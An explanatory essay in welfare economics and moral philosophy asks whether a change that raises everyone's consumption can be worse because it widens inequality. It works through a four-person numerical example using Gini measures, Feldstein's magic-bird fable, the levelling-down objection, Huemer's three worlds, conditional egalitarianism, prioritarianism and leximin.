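# Can a change that raises everyone's consumption be worse because it increases inequality?

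## What does it mean to call a change worse when everyone can consume more?

Economic growth can leave everyone with more to spend and still widen the gap between rich and poor. Some economists and philosophers think such a change can be worse than no change, or at least worse in one respect, because it increases inequality. Others reply that a change cannot be worse if it is better for each person. The dispute belongs to welfare economics, which ranks outcomes by how well people fare in them, and to the part of moral philosophy that *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) calls the ethics of distribution.

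Suppose the four people in a society consume 10, 20, 30 and 40 units a year. A new technology or the discovery of oil then raises their consumption to 11, 24, 45 and 120. Call this the four-person example. Everyone gains, and mean consumption doubles from 25 to 50. But the richest person gets 80 of the 100 extra units, and the poorest gets 1. The richest person's consumption rises from four times the poorest person's to almost eleven times.

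The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, rises from 0.25 to 0.435. It is 0 when all incomes are equal and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It equals the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people, counting each pair twice, divided by the square of the number of people and then by twice the mean. At the start the six gaps sum to 100, so the coefficient is 200 ÷ 16 ÷ 50 = 0.25. Afterwards they sum to 348, so it is 696 ÷ 16 ÷ 100 = 0.435.

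### Better off in what?

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. Cohen (1995), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality*, separates weak Pareto improvements, which benefit some and harm none, from strong ones, which benefit everyone. Measured in consumption, the four-person example is a strong one. The Pareto principle is the claim that every Pareto improvement in well-being makes the outcome better. (Cohen words it as a demand to make such improvements whenever they are feasible, which is a claim about what to do rather than about which outcome is better.)

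The principle is about well-being, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, but the figures in the example measure consumption. Parfit notes that people can be worse off than others by being poorer, less happy or less healthy, or by having shorter lives or fewer opportunities. He also points out that the same increase in resources usually does more for someone who has little. The 80 units that go to the richest person are therefore probably worth much less to them than eighty times what the single unit is worth to the poorest.

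So a Pareto improvement in consumption need not be one in well-being. Suppose the poorest person's extra unit comes with a much longer working week, or with a new sense of failure beside a neighbour who consumes 120. That person may be worse off despite consuming more. Differences in consumption can also overstate inequality in well-being. The economist Donald Boudreaux recalls eagerly turning down a lucrative offer from a Washington law firm in 1992 for a much lower-paid academic post. In *Open Letter to David Lay Williams*, Boudreaux (2026) argues that some differences in income reflect choices between money and other things people value, and that we can infer little from such differences about whose life is going better.

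Wealth, meaning what a person owns, is different from both income and consumption. The political theorist David Lay Williams answered Boudreaux that talk of income misses most of what matters about the very rich. Jeff Bezos reportedly earned $80,000 a year at Amazon while the value of his shares soared, and Williams remarks in *Is It All Just Envy?* that nobody would conclude he was poorer than an experienced schoolteacher. Income and consumption also differ from each other. Niño-Zarazúa, Roope and Tarp explain in *Global Inequality* that the poorest groups typically have a larger share of total consumption than of total income, so income inequality is usually greater than consumption inequality.

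### Ratios and gaps

"Inequality" is also ambiguous. Relative inequality depends on the ratios between incomes, and absolute inequality depends on the differences between them. The Gini coefficient is a relative measure, so it stays the same if all incomes double, even though every gap doubles. Multiplying the Gini coefficient by the mean income gives an absolute measure, which stays the same if everyone receives the same additional amount. The table compares the four-person example with two other ways of raising the mean to 50.

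| Consumption | Mean | Gini | Absolute Gini | Richest minus poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 30 |
| Four-person example: 11, 24, 45, 120 | 50 | 0.435 | 21.75 | 109 |
| Everyone doubles: 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 60 |
| Everyone gains 25: 35, 45, 55, 65 | 50 | 0.125 | 6.25 | 30 |

Neither relative nor absolute measures of inequality are the correct kind, and Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues give an example against each. If everyone's income doubles, a relative measure shows no change in inequality. But the richest person can now buy two yachts instead of one and the poorest two chickens instead of one, and many people would feel that inequality has risen. If everyone gains $1 million a year, an absolute measure shows no change, although the poorest are now millionaires too, and that seems equally odd.

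People disagree about whether inequality rises when every income grows in proportion. In *What might explain today's conflicting narratives on global inequality?*, Ravallion (2018) asked 460 of his students whether incomes of (1, 2, 3) or (2, 4, 6) were more unequal, and 56 per cent chose the second, although the ratios are identical. He acknowledges that the students are not a random sample. Measuring inequality by absolute gaps instead of ratios also reverses the global trend. Between 1988 and 2008 the relative Gini for global income fell from 0.72 to 0.71, while the absolute Gini, scaled to start at the same value, rose to 0.90.

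In the four-person example, relative and absolute inequality both rise, so switching measures doesn't remove the problem. Comparing successive household surveys in developing countries, Ravallion found that growth in mean incomes was only weakly correlated with growth in the relative Gini (0.18) but very strongly correlated with growth in the absolute Gini (0.90). An objection to widening absolute gaps as such therefore applies to nearly all growth, while an objection to widening ratios applies to much less of it.

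### Four things "worse" can mean

The mildest claim is that the change is worse in one respect. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends equality, compares a world where some people are at level 2,000 and others at 1,000 with one where the levels are 20 and 10. Many would judge the first world better, all things considered, but Temkin thinks it hard to deny that its inequality is worse, because the gap is 1,000 instead of 10. Someone can hold this view without wanting to go back to 20 and 10. Parfit (2012) argues that such a claim matters even if everyone agrees on which world to choose, because a moral theory can be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse, and that is a reason to reject it even if its overall rankings are acceptable.

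Calling the change worse all things considered is a much stronger claim, because it means that the added inequality outweighs the gains. Parfit illustrates the weighing with three outcomes, measured in units of well-being. In the first, everyone is at 150. In the second, half are at 199 and half at 200. In the third, half are at 101 and half at 200. Most people who care about both equality and the sum of benefits would rank the first outcome below the second and above the third. For cases between these, they have to rely on judgement because they have no formula.

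In moving from 150 for all to the third outcome, consumption falls by 49 for half the people, which is reason enough to hesitate whatever one thinks of inequality. Much public argument also concerns changes that leave some people with less. Boudreaux, in *What the Economics of Envy Can't Answer*, asks readers to choose between a society where everyone earns $50,000 and one where the average is $75,000 but incomes run from $30,000 to $3 million. That is a good question about trade-offs, but moving from the first society to the second would not be a Pareto improvement, since some people would earn less. In the four-person example no one's consumption falls, so if the change is worse overall, it must be for some other reason.

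A third verdict is that the change is unjust. Parfit separates the view that inequality is bad from the view that it is unjust. On the second view, the objection is to how people brought the inequality about, so there is injustice only if someone did wrong. If a gust of wind scatters goods unequally, no one has acted unjustly, though the result may still be regrettable. We therefore can't tell from the four numbers in the example whether the change is unjust. The oil may have just been under the richest person's land. But if a minister awarded the drilling rights to a cousin, that was an injustice even though everyone ended up consuming more, and one can condemn the award without wishing that the oil had stayed in the ground.

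Finally, a change can be better than the status quo but worse than another possible change. *When Justice Demands Inequality* (Thrasher and Hankins 2013) analyses in detail an example from G. A. Cohen's work. A woman would rather garden for $20,000 than work as a doctor for $20,000, but she will work as a doctor for $50,000. She is already much better off than most people, and medicine is no hardship to her except that she likes gardening more. Her society needs doctors. Everyone, including her, prefers her practising medicine for $50,000 to her gardening, so the switch to medicine at that salary is a Pareto improvement in terms of people's preferences. But everyone else would be happier still if she practised for $20,000, which would also leave more money for the worst off. The Pareto principle does not rank the two salaries, because she prefers the higher one and everyone else prefers the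 lower.

The poorest person in the four-person example can make the same comparison, since they get 11 and would have had 35 if everyone had gained 25. But the extra 100 units may exist only because one person stood to keep most of them. Boudreaux faults John Stuart Mill for supposing that the size of an economy's income is largely independent of how people divide it. To the extent that Boudreaux is right, the more equal split may never have been possible.

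### The magic bird

In *Reducing poverty, not inequality*, the economist Martin Feldstein (1999) argues against the intuition with a fable. A magic bird gives $1,000 to every subscriber of *The Public Interest*, the magazine he was writing for. The subscribers are better off than most Americans, so inequality in the country rises. Feldstein expects his readers to agree that the windfall is a good thing, and he thinks it would be wrong to regard it as morally suspect. He finds it hard to see how anyone could reject the principle that a change is good if it makes some people better off and no one worse off.

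He claims that a gain to a well-off person is good because it is a gain to that person. He does not base this on the rich saving more, inventing more or giving more to charity, though he thinks they may do all of these things.

None of this rules out progressive taxation. A tax on the rich that pays for help to the poor is not a Pareto improvement, because the taxpayers lose, so judging it means weighing losses against gains. Feldstein accepts that a person may do this by assuming that an extra $100 means less to a millionaire than to someone with an income of $10,000. If it counts for only a hundredth as much, moving $100 from the millionaire to the poorer person does far more good than harm, before counting any side effects of the tax. But a $100 gift to the millionaire that takes nothing from anyone else still does a little good. Anyone who condemns the gift must think its value is negative,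 and Feldstein says that people who treat any rise in the Gini as bad news are committed to that view.

The fable is a fair test of whether inequality is bad in itself. If it is, it should be bad here too, and many readers will see nothing bad. The philosopher Richard Arneson (2014) makes a similar argument on behalf of the person who stands to gain. He argues that it is unfair to leave someone's situation unimproved when improving it would harm nobody, and that replying that the improvement would increase inequality is "no answer at all". But he concedes that dismissing the reply in this way already assumes that equality has no value in itself, so it cannot prove the point to someone who thinks otherwise. The fable about the bird has the same limitation.

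The fable is a weaker guide to actual economies. In it, a thousand dollars is too little to buy political influence, nobody had to do anything questionable to get it, and people who do not subscribe need never hear of it. Feldstein attributes the real rise in top American incomes to education, entrepreneurship, longer hours and cheaper capital, and asserts that these raise some people's incomes without reducing anyone else's. That is an empirical claim, and the fable is not evidence for it.

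Branko Milanovic, an economist who studies inequality, changed the sums in Feldstein's example so that one person at a conference receives $20,000 and each of the others gets between 25 and 75 cents. Milanovic (2007), in *Why We All Care About Inequality (But Are Loath to Admit It)*, predicts that many would refuse the coins or throw them away, and would feel worse than if the bird had never come, because people read their income as a sign of how others value them. This is a guess about how people would react, but a plausible one. Feldstein had already set such reactions aside, since he counts only material well-being and dismisses the person pained by other people's riches as a "spiteful egalitarian". But counting only material well-being weakens his argument. It is hard to deny that a change is good if it makes some people's lives go better and no one's go worse, but easier if we know only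 that no one has fewer goods.

### Four ways to defend the intuition

Someone who still thinks the change from (10, 20, 30, 40) to (11, 24, 45, 120) is in some way worse can give at least four reasons, not all of which involve the same disagreement with Feldstein.

The most direct way to call such a change worse is to hold that inequality is bad in itself, even when it is bad for no one. Philosophers call this view telic egalitarianism, from the Greek word for an end or goal. A telic egalitarian can call the change worse in one respect and still accept it overall. Calling it worse overall, even if everyone's well-being has risen, means giving up the Pareto principle.

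Another defence appeals to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, a change that gives the poorest person only one unit in every hundred gained looks like a poor use of the gains. This objection is clearest when the change is compared with another way of sharing the gains. It is less obvious that priority for the worst off can count against a change that also benefits them.

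One can also accept the Pareto principle but deny that it applies here, because consumption doesn't capture all of well-being. Milanovic's conference is an example. In *The Core Value of Public Policy Should be Equality*, Glick, Lozada and Bush (2026) make the broader claim that humans evolved an aversion to inequality and suffer stress in unequal societies, so narrowing the gap would raise well-being whatever happened to output. If they are right, the person whose consumption rose from 10 to 11 may have lost more well-being to inequality than the extra unit added.

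The remaining defence is that wealth brings power. Milanovic, in *In defense of equality (without welfare economics)*, warns that economic inequality spreads into politics until "one person, one vote" gives way to "one dollar, one vote". Boudreaux replies to older critics of riches, such as Plato, that fortunes in their day came from oppression and special privilege far more often than fortunes do now. Williams thinks this misses the worry, because someone who made a fortune honestly can use it to bend the law just as well as someone who did not. This defence depends on how much the richest of the four people owns, which we cannot infer from a consumption figure of 120.

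## Can inequality be bad if it harms no one?

Suppose the change in the four-person example has no effect on envy, stress or political power, and the figures 11, 24, 45 and 120 measure how well each person's life goes, not just how much each person consumes. Everyone is then better off than before. Telic egalitarians can still object that the change makes things worse in one respect, because some people are now further behind others.

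In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) explains the thought in terms of fairness. He holds that it is unfair, and therefore bad, for one person to be worse off than another through no fault or choice of their own. If three of the four people freely chose an easier life while the fourth worked for the extra units, Temkin would not consider the resulting inequality bad, since he thinks deserved inequalities, if there are any, are not bad at all. He also rejects the charge that egalitarians are merely envious, since someone can condemn the gap between a clan leader of the distant past and his followers while living far better than any of them did.

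### Bad in itself, or badly brought about?

Parfit devised a case that separates the badness of inequality from the badness of its effects. In the Divided World, two halves of humanity live on either side of an ocean that no one has crossed, and neither half knows that the other exists. In one possible state of this world, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In another, everyone is at 140. The average is higher in the unequal state, but some people think that state worse overall. They cannot appeal to envy or domination, because the two halves have no contact. If the inequality is what makes it worse, then inequality is bad in itself. (A prioritarian would also prefer 140 for all, but because of how badly off the people at 100 are, not because others are at 200.)

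Parfit contrasts this view with deontic egalitarianism, which holds that we should sometimes aim for equality, but never because it makes the outcome better. A deontic egalitarian might hold, for example, that people who produce something together owe each other equal shares. Such duties often hold only within a limited group, such as people who cooperate or members of one community. No one in the Divided World has broken them, so a deontic egalitarian has no objection to the unequal state.

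The two views also differ about luck. Parfit describes a series of cases, starting with manna that falls from the sky in unequal amounts. In the next case, people work equally hard and equally well, but on land of unequal richness. Then the land is the same but their inborn talents differ, and after that only their effort differs. An oil strike under one person's land belongs near the start of this series. A telic egalitarian regrets the resulting gap and has a reason to share the oil. A deontic egalitarian may say that anyone who divides resources should divide them equally, but that nobody divided the oil. Parfit thinks this is a stronger position for conservatives than claiming a right to the oil, because if there is no argument for redistribution, they don't need one against it.

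He also argues that if the landowner's advantage comes from luck, the landowner may have no principled claim to keep it, but it doesn't follow that everyone should get the same amount. A utilitarian agrees that the advantage is arbitrary, but would divide the oil in whatever way produces the largest total benefit.

Deontic egalitarianism is about what people ought to do, not about which outcomes are better. Deontic egalitarians can therefore condemn whoever arranged an unequal change, but they cannot on that ground rank (11, 24, 45, 120) below (10, 20, 30, 40). Only telic egalitarians can say that the inequality makes the outcome itself worse even when it harms nobody, and their view faces a well-known difficulty.

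### Levelling down

Telic egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself, so they must regard its disappearance as an improvement in one respect, however it happens. Parfit illustrates the problem with a case in which all children are born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons move one eye from each sighted twin to the blind one. Some people would object that newborns have a right to keep their own eyes, but Parfit is inclined to think the policy justified, and it greatly benefits the blind twins. If the surgeons instead removed both of each sighted twin's eyes and gave them to nobody, the inequality would also disappear. A telic egalitarian would have to call that an improvement in one respect, even though it benefits no one.

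This is the levelling-down objection, and it applies to the four-person example. Suppose a disaster cuts consumption from (11, 24, 45, 120) back to (10, 20, 30, 40). Everyone is worse off, including the poorest, but on the telic view the disaster has made things better in one respect by reducing inequality.

Parfit's objection is that there would be nothing good about blinding people for the sake of equality. Most telic egalitarians are pluralists, meaning that they value well-being as well as equality, so they can say that blinding people would be terrible on balance and need not recommend such disasters. Parfit accepts this, but it does not answer his objection.

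Parfit thinks that the reply that inequality is always bad for the people who are worse off confuses two questions. It is bad for me that I am not as well off as you, but it is much harder to believe that your being well off is bad for me if I have never heard of you. If it were, a misfortune in America would have made Europeans' lives go better before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. Even if we accepted that, the reply would not defend the telic view in cases where everyone becomes worse off, because the people who were already worse off would still lose in other ways.

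### Temkin and the Slogan

Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is blind. He doesn't think we should therefore blind anybody: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some."

Temkin defends this answer by attacking the Slogan, his name for a principle that he thinks gives the levelling-down objection most of its force. The Slogan is that one situation cannot be worse (or better) than another if it is worse (or better) for no one. It threatens pluralism only if it means that the situation cannot be worse in any respect. If it applied only to how situations compare overall, a pluralist could accept it and still think universal blindness good in one respect. Temkin thinks the Slogan underlies much of economics and philosophy, including the common view that it is irrational to pass up a Pareto improvement.

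One of Temkin's counterexamples is a version of Parfit's non-identity problem. A generation can have children now and use up its resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If it doesn't wait, the parents fare a little better, and their children fare much worse than the later children would have. But the later children would have been different people. The children who exist would never have lived under the other policy, so using up the resources is worse for no one. Most people still think it is the worse policy. This is a problem for the Slogan as Temkin states it, but its defenders can restrict it to choices that don't affect who comes to exist. The restricted Slogan still applies to the four-person example and the blinding of the sighted, so the egalitarian needs another counterexample.

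Temkin's second case involves the same people throughout. In an imagined afterlife, saints fare well and sinners fare badly. The sinners' condition then improves until they are better off than the saints, whose condition stays the same, so nobody loses anything. Temkin expects most people to find something bad in mass murderers faring better than saints, and he calls the ideal behind this judgement proportional justice.

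The philosopher John Broome replied that the change is bad for the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for a person. Temkin doubts this. The saints might live in a separate heaven and never learn about the sinners, or they might know and be happy for them because they are saints. Temkin also imagines a world that contains only sinners, all of them faring better than even saints would deserve. He still sees an injustice there, and it can hardly be bad for the sinners, who benefit from it. Broome sees no injustice in that world, because he takes retribution to concern only how people fare relative to one another. Temkin seems right, at least about what believers in retribution think, since they usually hold that a punishment can be too harsh for a crime whatever anyone else receives.

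Parfit doesn't believe that anyone deserves to suffer, but his reasons support Temkin's case. Parfit rejects retribution because he thinks it requires an incoherent kind of free will. He doesn't think it would be enough to object that Hitler's suffering would have done Hitler no good. Someone who agrees with him about that is no longer relying on the Slogan.

Temkin also questions why anyone should expect the Slogan to be true, since what is good for a person and what makes an outcome good are different questions. Even if only experiences can be good or bad for people, other things might still affect how good an outcome is. One could save the Slogan by counting justice, or equality itself, as good for people. But then egalitarians could accept the Slogan and say that inequality is always bad for someone.

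He concludes that we should value several things and expect them to conflict. His comparison of a world at levels 20 and 10 with one at 2,000 and 1,000 shows such a conflict only if we measure inequality by absolute gaps, since the ratio is the same in both worlds. To show a conflict using ratios, we would need a case like the four-person example, in which relative inequality rises too.

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies that the levelling-down objection does not depend on the Slogan. He grants that an outcome might be better in some way though better for no one, for instance because wrongdoers get the punishment they deserve or people keep their promises. The objection requires only the judgement that it would be in no way better if everyone suffered misfortunes that left them equally badly off. People who make that judgement may realise that they never cared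 about equality itself, and wanted wealth distributed more equally because the poor would gain.

Temkin had already complained that "an insistent denial hardly constitutes an argument". This is partly fair, because without the Slogan the levelling-down objection is a judgement about a case rather than a deduction from a principle that most people accept. But Temkin also relies on a judgement about a case when he appeals to the saints and sinners. Parfit thinks the objection has considerable force but is not decisive, which seems about right. It should trouble anyone who sees nothing good in universal blindness, but it will not persuade someone who still finds it unfair that some can see and others cannot.

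### How much can inequality weigh?

A pluralist who keeps the telic view must still decide whether added inequality can make a change worse overall even though everyone gains. Parfit calls those who say it can "Strong egalitarians". Moderates think that when greater inequality is worse for no one, the benefits always outweigh its badness.

Parfit argues that Moderates can give inequality more than a trivial role. If no one loses, inequality can rise a lot only if some people gain a lot. If everyone starts at 100 and half of them rise to 101, then to 110, then to 200, inequality and the benefits both grow at each stage, roughly in step. A Moderate can approve of all three changes and still condemn a move from 100 for all to half at 70 and half at 200, even though the winners gain more than three times what the losers lose. Moderates would call the change in the four-person example worse in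 one respect but better overall.

Whether anyone can consistently be a Moderate depends on how they measure the badness of inequality. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, examines a measure that Temkin has favoured. Each person has a complaint against everyone who is better off, equal to the gap between them, unless the gap is the worse-off person's own fault. The badness of the inequality is the sum of all these complaints. The simplest pluralist formula then looks like this:

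overall value = total well-being − (weight × sum of complaints)

In the four-person example, if nobody is at fault, the complaints are the same pairwise gaps that go into the Gini coefficient, and their sum rises by 248. Total well-being rises by 100, so the change makes things worse overall if the weight on complaints is more than 100 ÷ 248, or about 0.4.

Gustafsson's argument uses an even simpler case, in which everyone in a population of n people is at level 1 and one of them rises to level 2. Total well-being goes up by one unit, but each of the other n − 1 people now has a complaint of one unit, so total complaints go up by n − 1. The change is better overall only if the weight on complaints is less than 1 ÷ (n − 1). With four people that means less than a third, and with 10,001 people it means less than one ten-thousandth. Since a population can be as large as we like, no weight above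 zero is small enough for every population. Making the gain smaller doesn't help, because the complaints shrink in the same proportion.

The same problem arises when everyone gains, not just one person. Suppose a unit of complaint counts for a tenth of a unit of well-being. In a group of 101 equally well-off people, one person gains 1 unit and each of the other hundred gains 0.05. Well-being rises by 6 units. Complaints rise by 95 units, 0.95 for each of the hundred, which count for 9.5 units of well-being. By this formula, the change is worse overall, although everyone is better off. In a country of millions, a weight of a tenth would make inequality outweigh well-being in almost any comparison.

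So pluralists who add up complaints and give them a fixed weight cannot be Moderates unless that weight is practically zero. They could instead use average well-being and the average gap between pairs. When one person rises by one unit, average well-being rises by 1/n and the average gap rises by 2/n. The gain outweighs the added inequality as long as the weight on the average gap is less than a half, however many people there are. In the four-person example, average well-being rises by 25 and the average gap rises from 16.7 to 58. Even at a weight of a half, the added inequality counts for 20.7, so the change is still slightly better overall.

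Gustafsson agrees that average measures and the Gini coefficient avoid the problem, but points out that using them means abandoning Temkin's reason for adding. Temkin thinks that if it is bad for one person to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, it must be worse for two people to be. Yet adding has an odd consequence, which Temkin noticed himself. For any population with enormous gaps between rich and poor, there is some larger population with tiny gaps whose inequality counts as worse because it contains so many pairs of people.

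The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius suggested avoiding this result by counting relations of equality between people as good. Gustafsson replies that this makes the levelling-down problem worse, because raising one person above the others also destroys n − 1 relations of equality. He thinks a cap on the total badness of inequality would also fail, because in large populations the cap would have to be so low that inequality hardly counted. For a Moderate, averaging looks like the best option.

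A pluralist could also give inequality a heavy weight and say that destroying people's gains is wrong even when it would improve the outcome, because what we may do to people does not depend only on which outcome is best. This would rule out levelling down the richest person, but the gain for everyone would still have made the outcome worse.

### Huemer's three worlds

In *Against Equality and Priority*, Huemer (2012) argues that inequality does not matter in itself. He compares three possible worlds, on a scale where a life at level 1 is barely worth living.

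| World | Who exists, and at what level | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One million people at 101 | 101 million | 101 |
| A+ | The same million at 102, and another million at 1 | 103 million | 51.5 |
| B | The same two million people as in A+, all at 50 | 100 million | 50 |

His argument has three premises:

- **Weak Pareto:** a world is better than another if its total well-being is higher and everyone who would exist in either world would prefer it out of informed self-interest, provided that nobody in it is undeserving and the worlds don't differ in other morally relevant ways. So A+ is better than A.
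- **The Unrepugnant Premiss:** if neither of two worlds contains any inequality, and they differ only in their distributions of well-being, the one with both the higher total and the higher average is better. So A is better than B.
- **Transitivity:** if one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. So A+ is better than B.

The conclusion is awkward for egalitarians because A+ and B contain the same people. B is perfectly equal and its total is only about 3 per cent lower than that of A+, so egalitarians would normally prefer B, as would prioritarians. Huemer reasons that if equality makes no difference in such a typical case, it never does.

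An egalitarian might say that inequality matters only in comparisons between worlds with the same people. Then B could be better than A+, and A+ better than A, while A is better than B. Accepting all three means giving up Transitivity, as Temkin has been willing to do. Huemer objects that someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would pay a little to swap X for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X, and would end up with X again but less money.

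Weak Pareto looks easier to resist, because applying it to A and A+ means comparing a life with no life. The second million people do not exist in A, so they have no well-being there to compare with their level of 1 in A+. Huemer first replies that A+ is at least not worse for them and is better for the original million.

In *Parity and Pareto*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a Pareto principle worded with "not worse" instead of "at least as good" leads to circular rankings when some options are incommensurable. Suppose existence and non-existence are incommensurable for a person. Each pair below lists Ann's level first and Bob's second, with a dash for someone who never exists. The principle ranks (10, –) above (9, 5), because Ann is better off and never existing is not worse for Bob. By the same reasoning, (9, 5) ranks above (–, 4), which ranks above (11, 3), which ranks above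 (10, –). Huemer's full principle avoids this circle because it also requires a higher total, but the argument for A+ then depends on that higher total, not just on the idea that what is good for everyone must be good.

Huemer's main reply is that we should treat non-existence as equivalent to level zero. He argues that a life of constant agony is worse than no life, so by symmetry a life worth living is better than none, and that someone with a good life would say they were glad to have been born. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that adding such a life makes the world better. Huemer supports ranking A above B by checking it against eight theories of how to rank populations, but he doesn't do the same for ranking A+ above A, and some of the eight count against it. Average utilitarianism ranks A higher because its average is 101, compared with 51.5 for A+. Critical-level theories,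 on which a life adds value to the world only if it is above some threshold, rank A higher whenever the threshold is above 2. So one can reject Weak Pareto here without valuing equality, which matters because Huemer complains that an objection based only on egalitarianism would beg the question.

Huemer's worlds resemble those in a puzzle of Parfit's, but Parfit made a weaker claim about A+. In *Acts and Outcomes*, Parfit (1996) said that most of us would believe A+ "would not be worse" than A. That isn't enough for Huemer's argument, because if A+ and A are incommensurable, A+ can be no worse than A, and A can be better than B, without A+ being better than B.

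Egalitarians can also reject the premise that a million barely worthwhile lives improve the world, if they are more confident that B is better than A+. Huemer replies that intuitions about equality differ between left and right while his premises appeal to almost everyone, but he cites no survey to show this. His earlier paper, *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), defends the view that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than any given population of happy people, and suggests that several biases may distort the contrary intuition. If common intuitions about population sizes are that unreliable, they are a weak basis for rejecting equality. Huemer's argument shows that egalitarians need a view about population ethics, but it is far from showing that equality has no value.

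### Equality only when someone benefits

Some egalitarians have tried to revise the telic view so that it no longer implies that levelling down is in any way good. The political philosopher Andrew Mason proposed conditional egalitarianism, which is roughly the view that equality is valuable in itself, but only when it benefits at least one person. Universal blindness benefits no one, so on this view there is nothing good about it.

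The revision changes the conclusion about the four-person example. Going back to (10, 20, 30, 40) would benefit no one, so its greater equality does not count in its favour, and the change is not worse in any respect. But if everyone could instead have gained 25 units, ending at (35, 45, 55, 65), three of the four people would have preferred that outcome, so its greater equality does count. A conditional egalitarian can therefore object to how the gains were divided without objecting to the growth.

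Holtug (2007), in *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism*, argues that this is not a plausible escape from the levelling-down objection. One difficulty is that the simple version of the condition is all-or-nothing. Suppose two people are at 100 and 200. If the richer one falls to 100, the new equality has no value, because no one has benefited. If both end up at 101, the poorer one has gained one unit, and closing the whole gap now counts as good. It is hard to see why so small a benefit should make so much difference.

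Holtug also offered a more precise formulation, with a clause about how additional benefits affect equality. Oshitani (2025), in *Positional conditional egalitarianism*, finds that formulation inconsistent and adds a requirement of impartiality, so that the evaluation doesn't depend on which individual is in which position. Suppose two people are at (10, 20). A move to (11, 8) benefits the first person, while a move to (8, 11) benefits neither, although the two results differ only in who has which level. If we compare positions instead of individuals, both moves lower the worse-off position from 10 to 8 and the better-off position from 20 to 11. No position benefits, so the increase in equality doesn't count in favor of either move.

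The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen make a more thorough revision, which they call a common-good conception of equality. They take the available distribution with the highest average welfare and define the ideal as an equal division of its total. They measure a world's injustice by its distance from this ideal, not by how far apart people are. They hold that an outcome that is better for some and worse for no one is always less unjust, so on their view levelling down is not a move towards equality.

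Suppose the four people could have had at most 200 units between them, so the ideal is 50 each. Before the change, they fall short of it by 40, 30, 20 and 10, a total of 100. Afterwards, three of them fall short by 39, 26 and 5, a total of 70, and the richest person is 70 above it. If only shortfalls count, the change brings the world closer to the ideal. If the richest person's excess counts in the same way, the total distance from the ideal rises from 100 to 140. Christiano and Braynen therefore cannot be measuring injustice by plain distance from the ideal, since some Pareto improvements would then count as increasing injustice.

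Critics can ask whether this is still a theory of equality. If everyone is at 10 when everyone could have been at 50, there is no inequality in the ordinary sense, but on the common-good conception the world is far from the egalitarian ideal. A defender can answer that the problem with inequality was always that some people got less than an equal share of what was available, and that destroying the surplus gives nobody a larger share. An egalitarian who accepts this answer can no longer say that the added inequality makes the four-person change worse in any respect. The remaining complaint is that three people still fall short of an equal share, by 70 units in total.

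## Do views that favour the worst off reject the change?

Someone can reject telic egalitarianism, perhaps because of the levelling-down objection, and still care most about the people at the bottom. If the numbers in the four-person example again stand for well-being, all the main theories that favour the worst off rank (11, 24, 45, 120) above (10, 20, 30, 40), even though the poorest person gets only 1 of the 100 extra units.

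### Why every gain counts

Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, express the view as a formula for the value of an outcome, which amounts to this:

value = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

Each w is one person's level of well-being, and f is a strictly increasing, concave function. "Strictly increasing" means that more well-being always gives a higher value of f. "Concave" means that an extra unit of well-being never adds more to f for a better-off person than for a worse-off one. The view gives real priority to the worse off only if the extra unit adds less for the better-off person.

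The Pareto principle follows at once. If someone gains and no one loses, at least one term in the sum goes up and none goes down, so the sum goes up. The proof uses only the fact that f is increasing, so it makes no difference how strongly f favours the worse off. (It covers known outcomes. Risky choices are harder for prioritarians.)

If f is the square root, for example, the sum rises from 19.4 to 25.9. The poorest person's single unit counts for about 2.7 times as much as the average unit that goes to the richest, but the richest person's gain is so large that it accounts for 72 per cent of the improvement. A prioritarian could choose a function that flattens out sooner, so that the richest person's 80 units hardly count. But those units can never count against the change, so a prioritarian has to agree with Feldstein that a free gift to a millionaire does a little good.

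Maximin ranks outcomes only by how well off the worst-off person is. If everyone gains, that level must rise, even if a different person becomes the worst off. Whoever is worst off after the change had less before it, and the old minimum was no higher than what they had then. In the example, the minimum rises from 10 to 11, so maximin favours the change.

Now suppose only the richest person gains, so the result is (10, 20, 30, 120). The minimum is still 10, so maximin ranks the two outcomes as equally good. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next positions up until two differ, and it prefers the change because 120 is more than 40. Leximin also favours any other change that benefits someone and harms no one. No position can fall without someone losing. For the third-lowest level to fall, for example, at least three people would have to be below the old level, where there were at most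 two before, so someone would have lost. Since no position has fallen and someone has gained, some position must have risen, and the lowest position that differs is therefore higher than before.

| Change from (10, 20, 30, 40) to | Maximin | Leximin | Prioritarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 24, 45, 120) | Better | Better | Better |
| (10, 20, 30, 120) | Equally good | Better | Better |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | Equally good | Worse | Worse |

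The last row is a good reason to prefer leximin to maximin. Under maximin, a disaster that lowered three people to the level of the fourth would make the outcome no worse.

### Another way of sharing the gain

People who hold these views can still object to the change, because a better one may have been available. Suppose a different tax system would have led to (20, 35, 55, 75). The total is 185 instead of 200, since redistribution usually reduces total consumption, but everyone still gains and three of the four people do better than under the actual change. The Gini coefficient stays at 0.25. Leximin ranks this alternative first, the actual change second and the starting point last, because the alternative has the highest minimum, 20. The Pareto principle doesn't rank the alternative against the actual change, because the richest person prefers 120 to 75.

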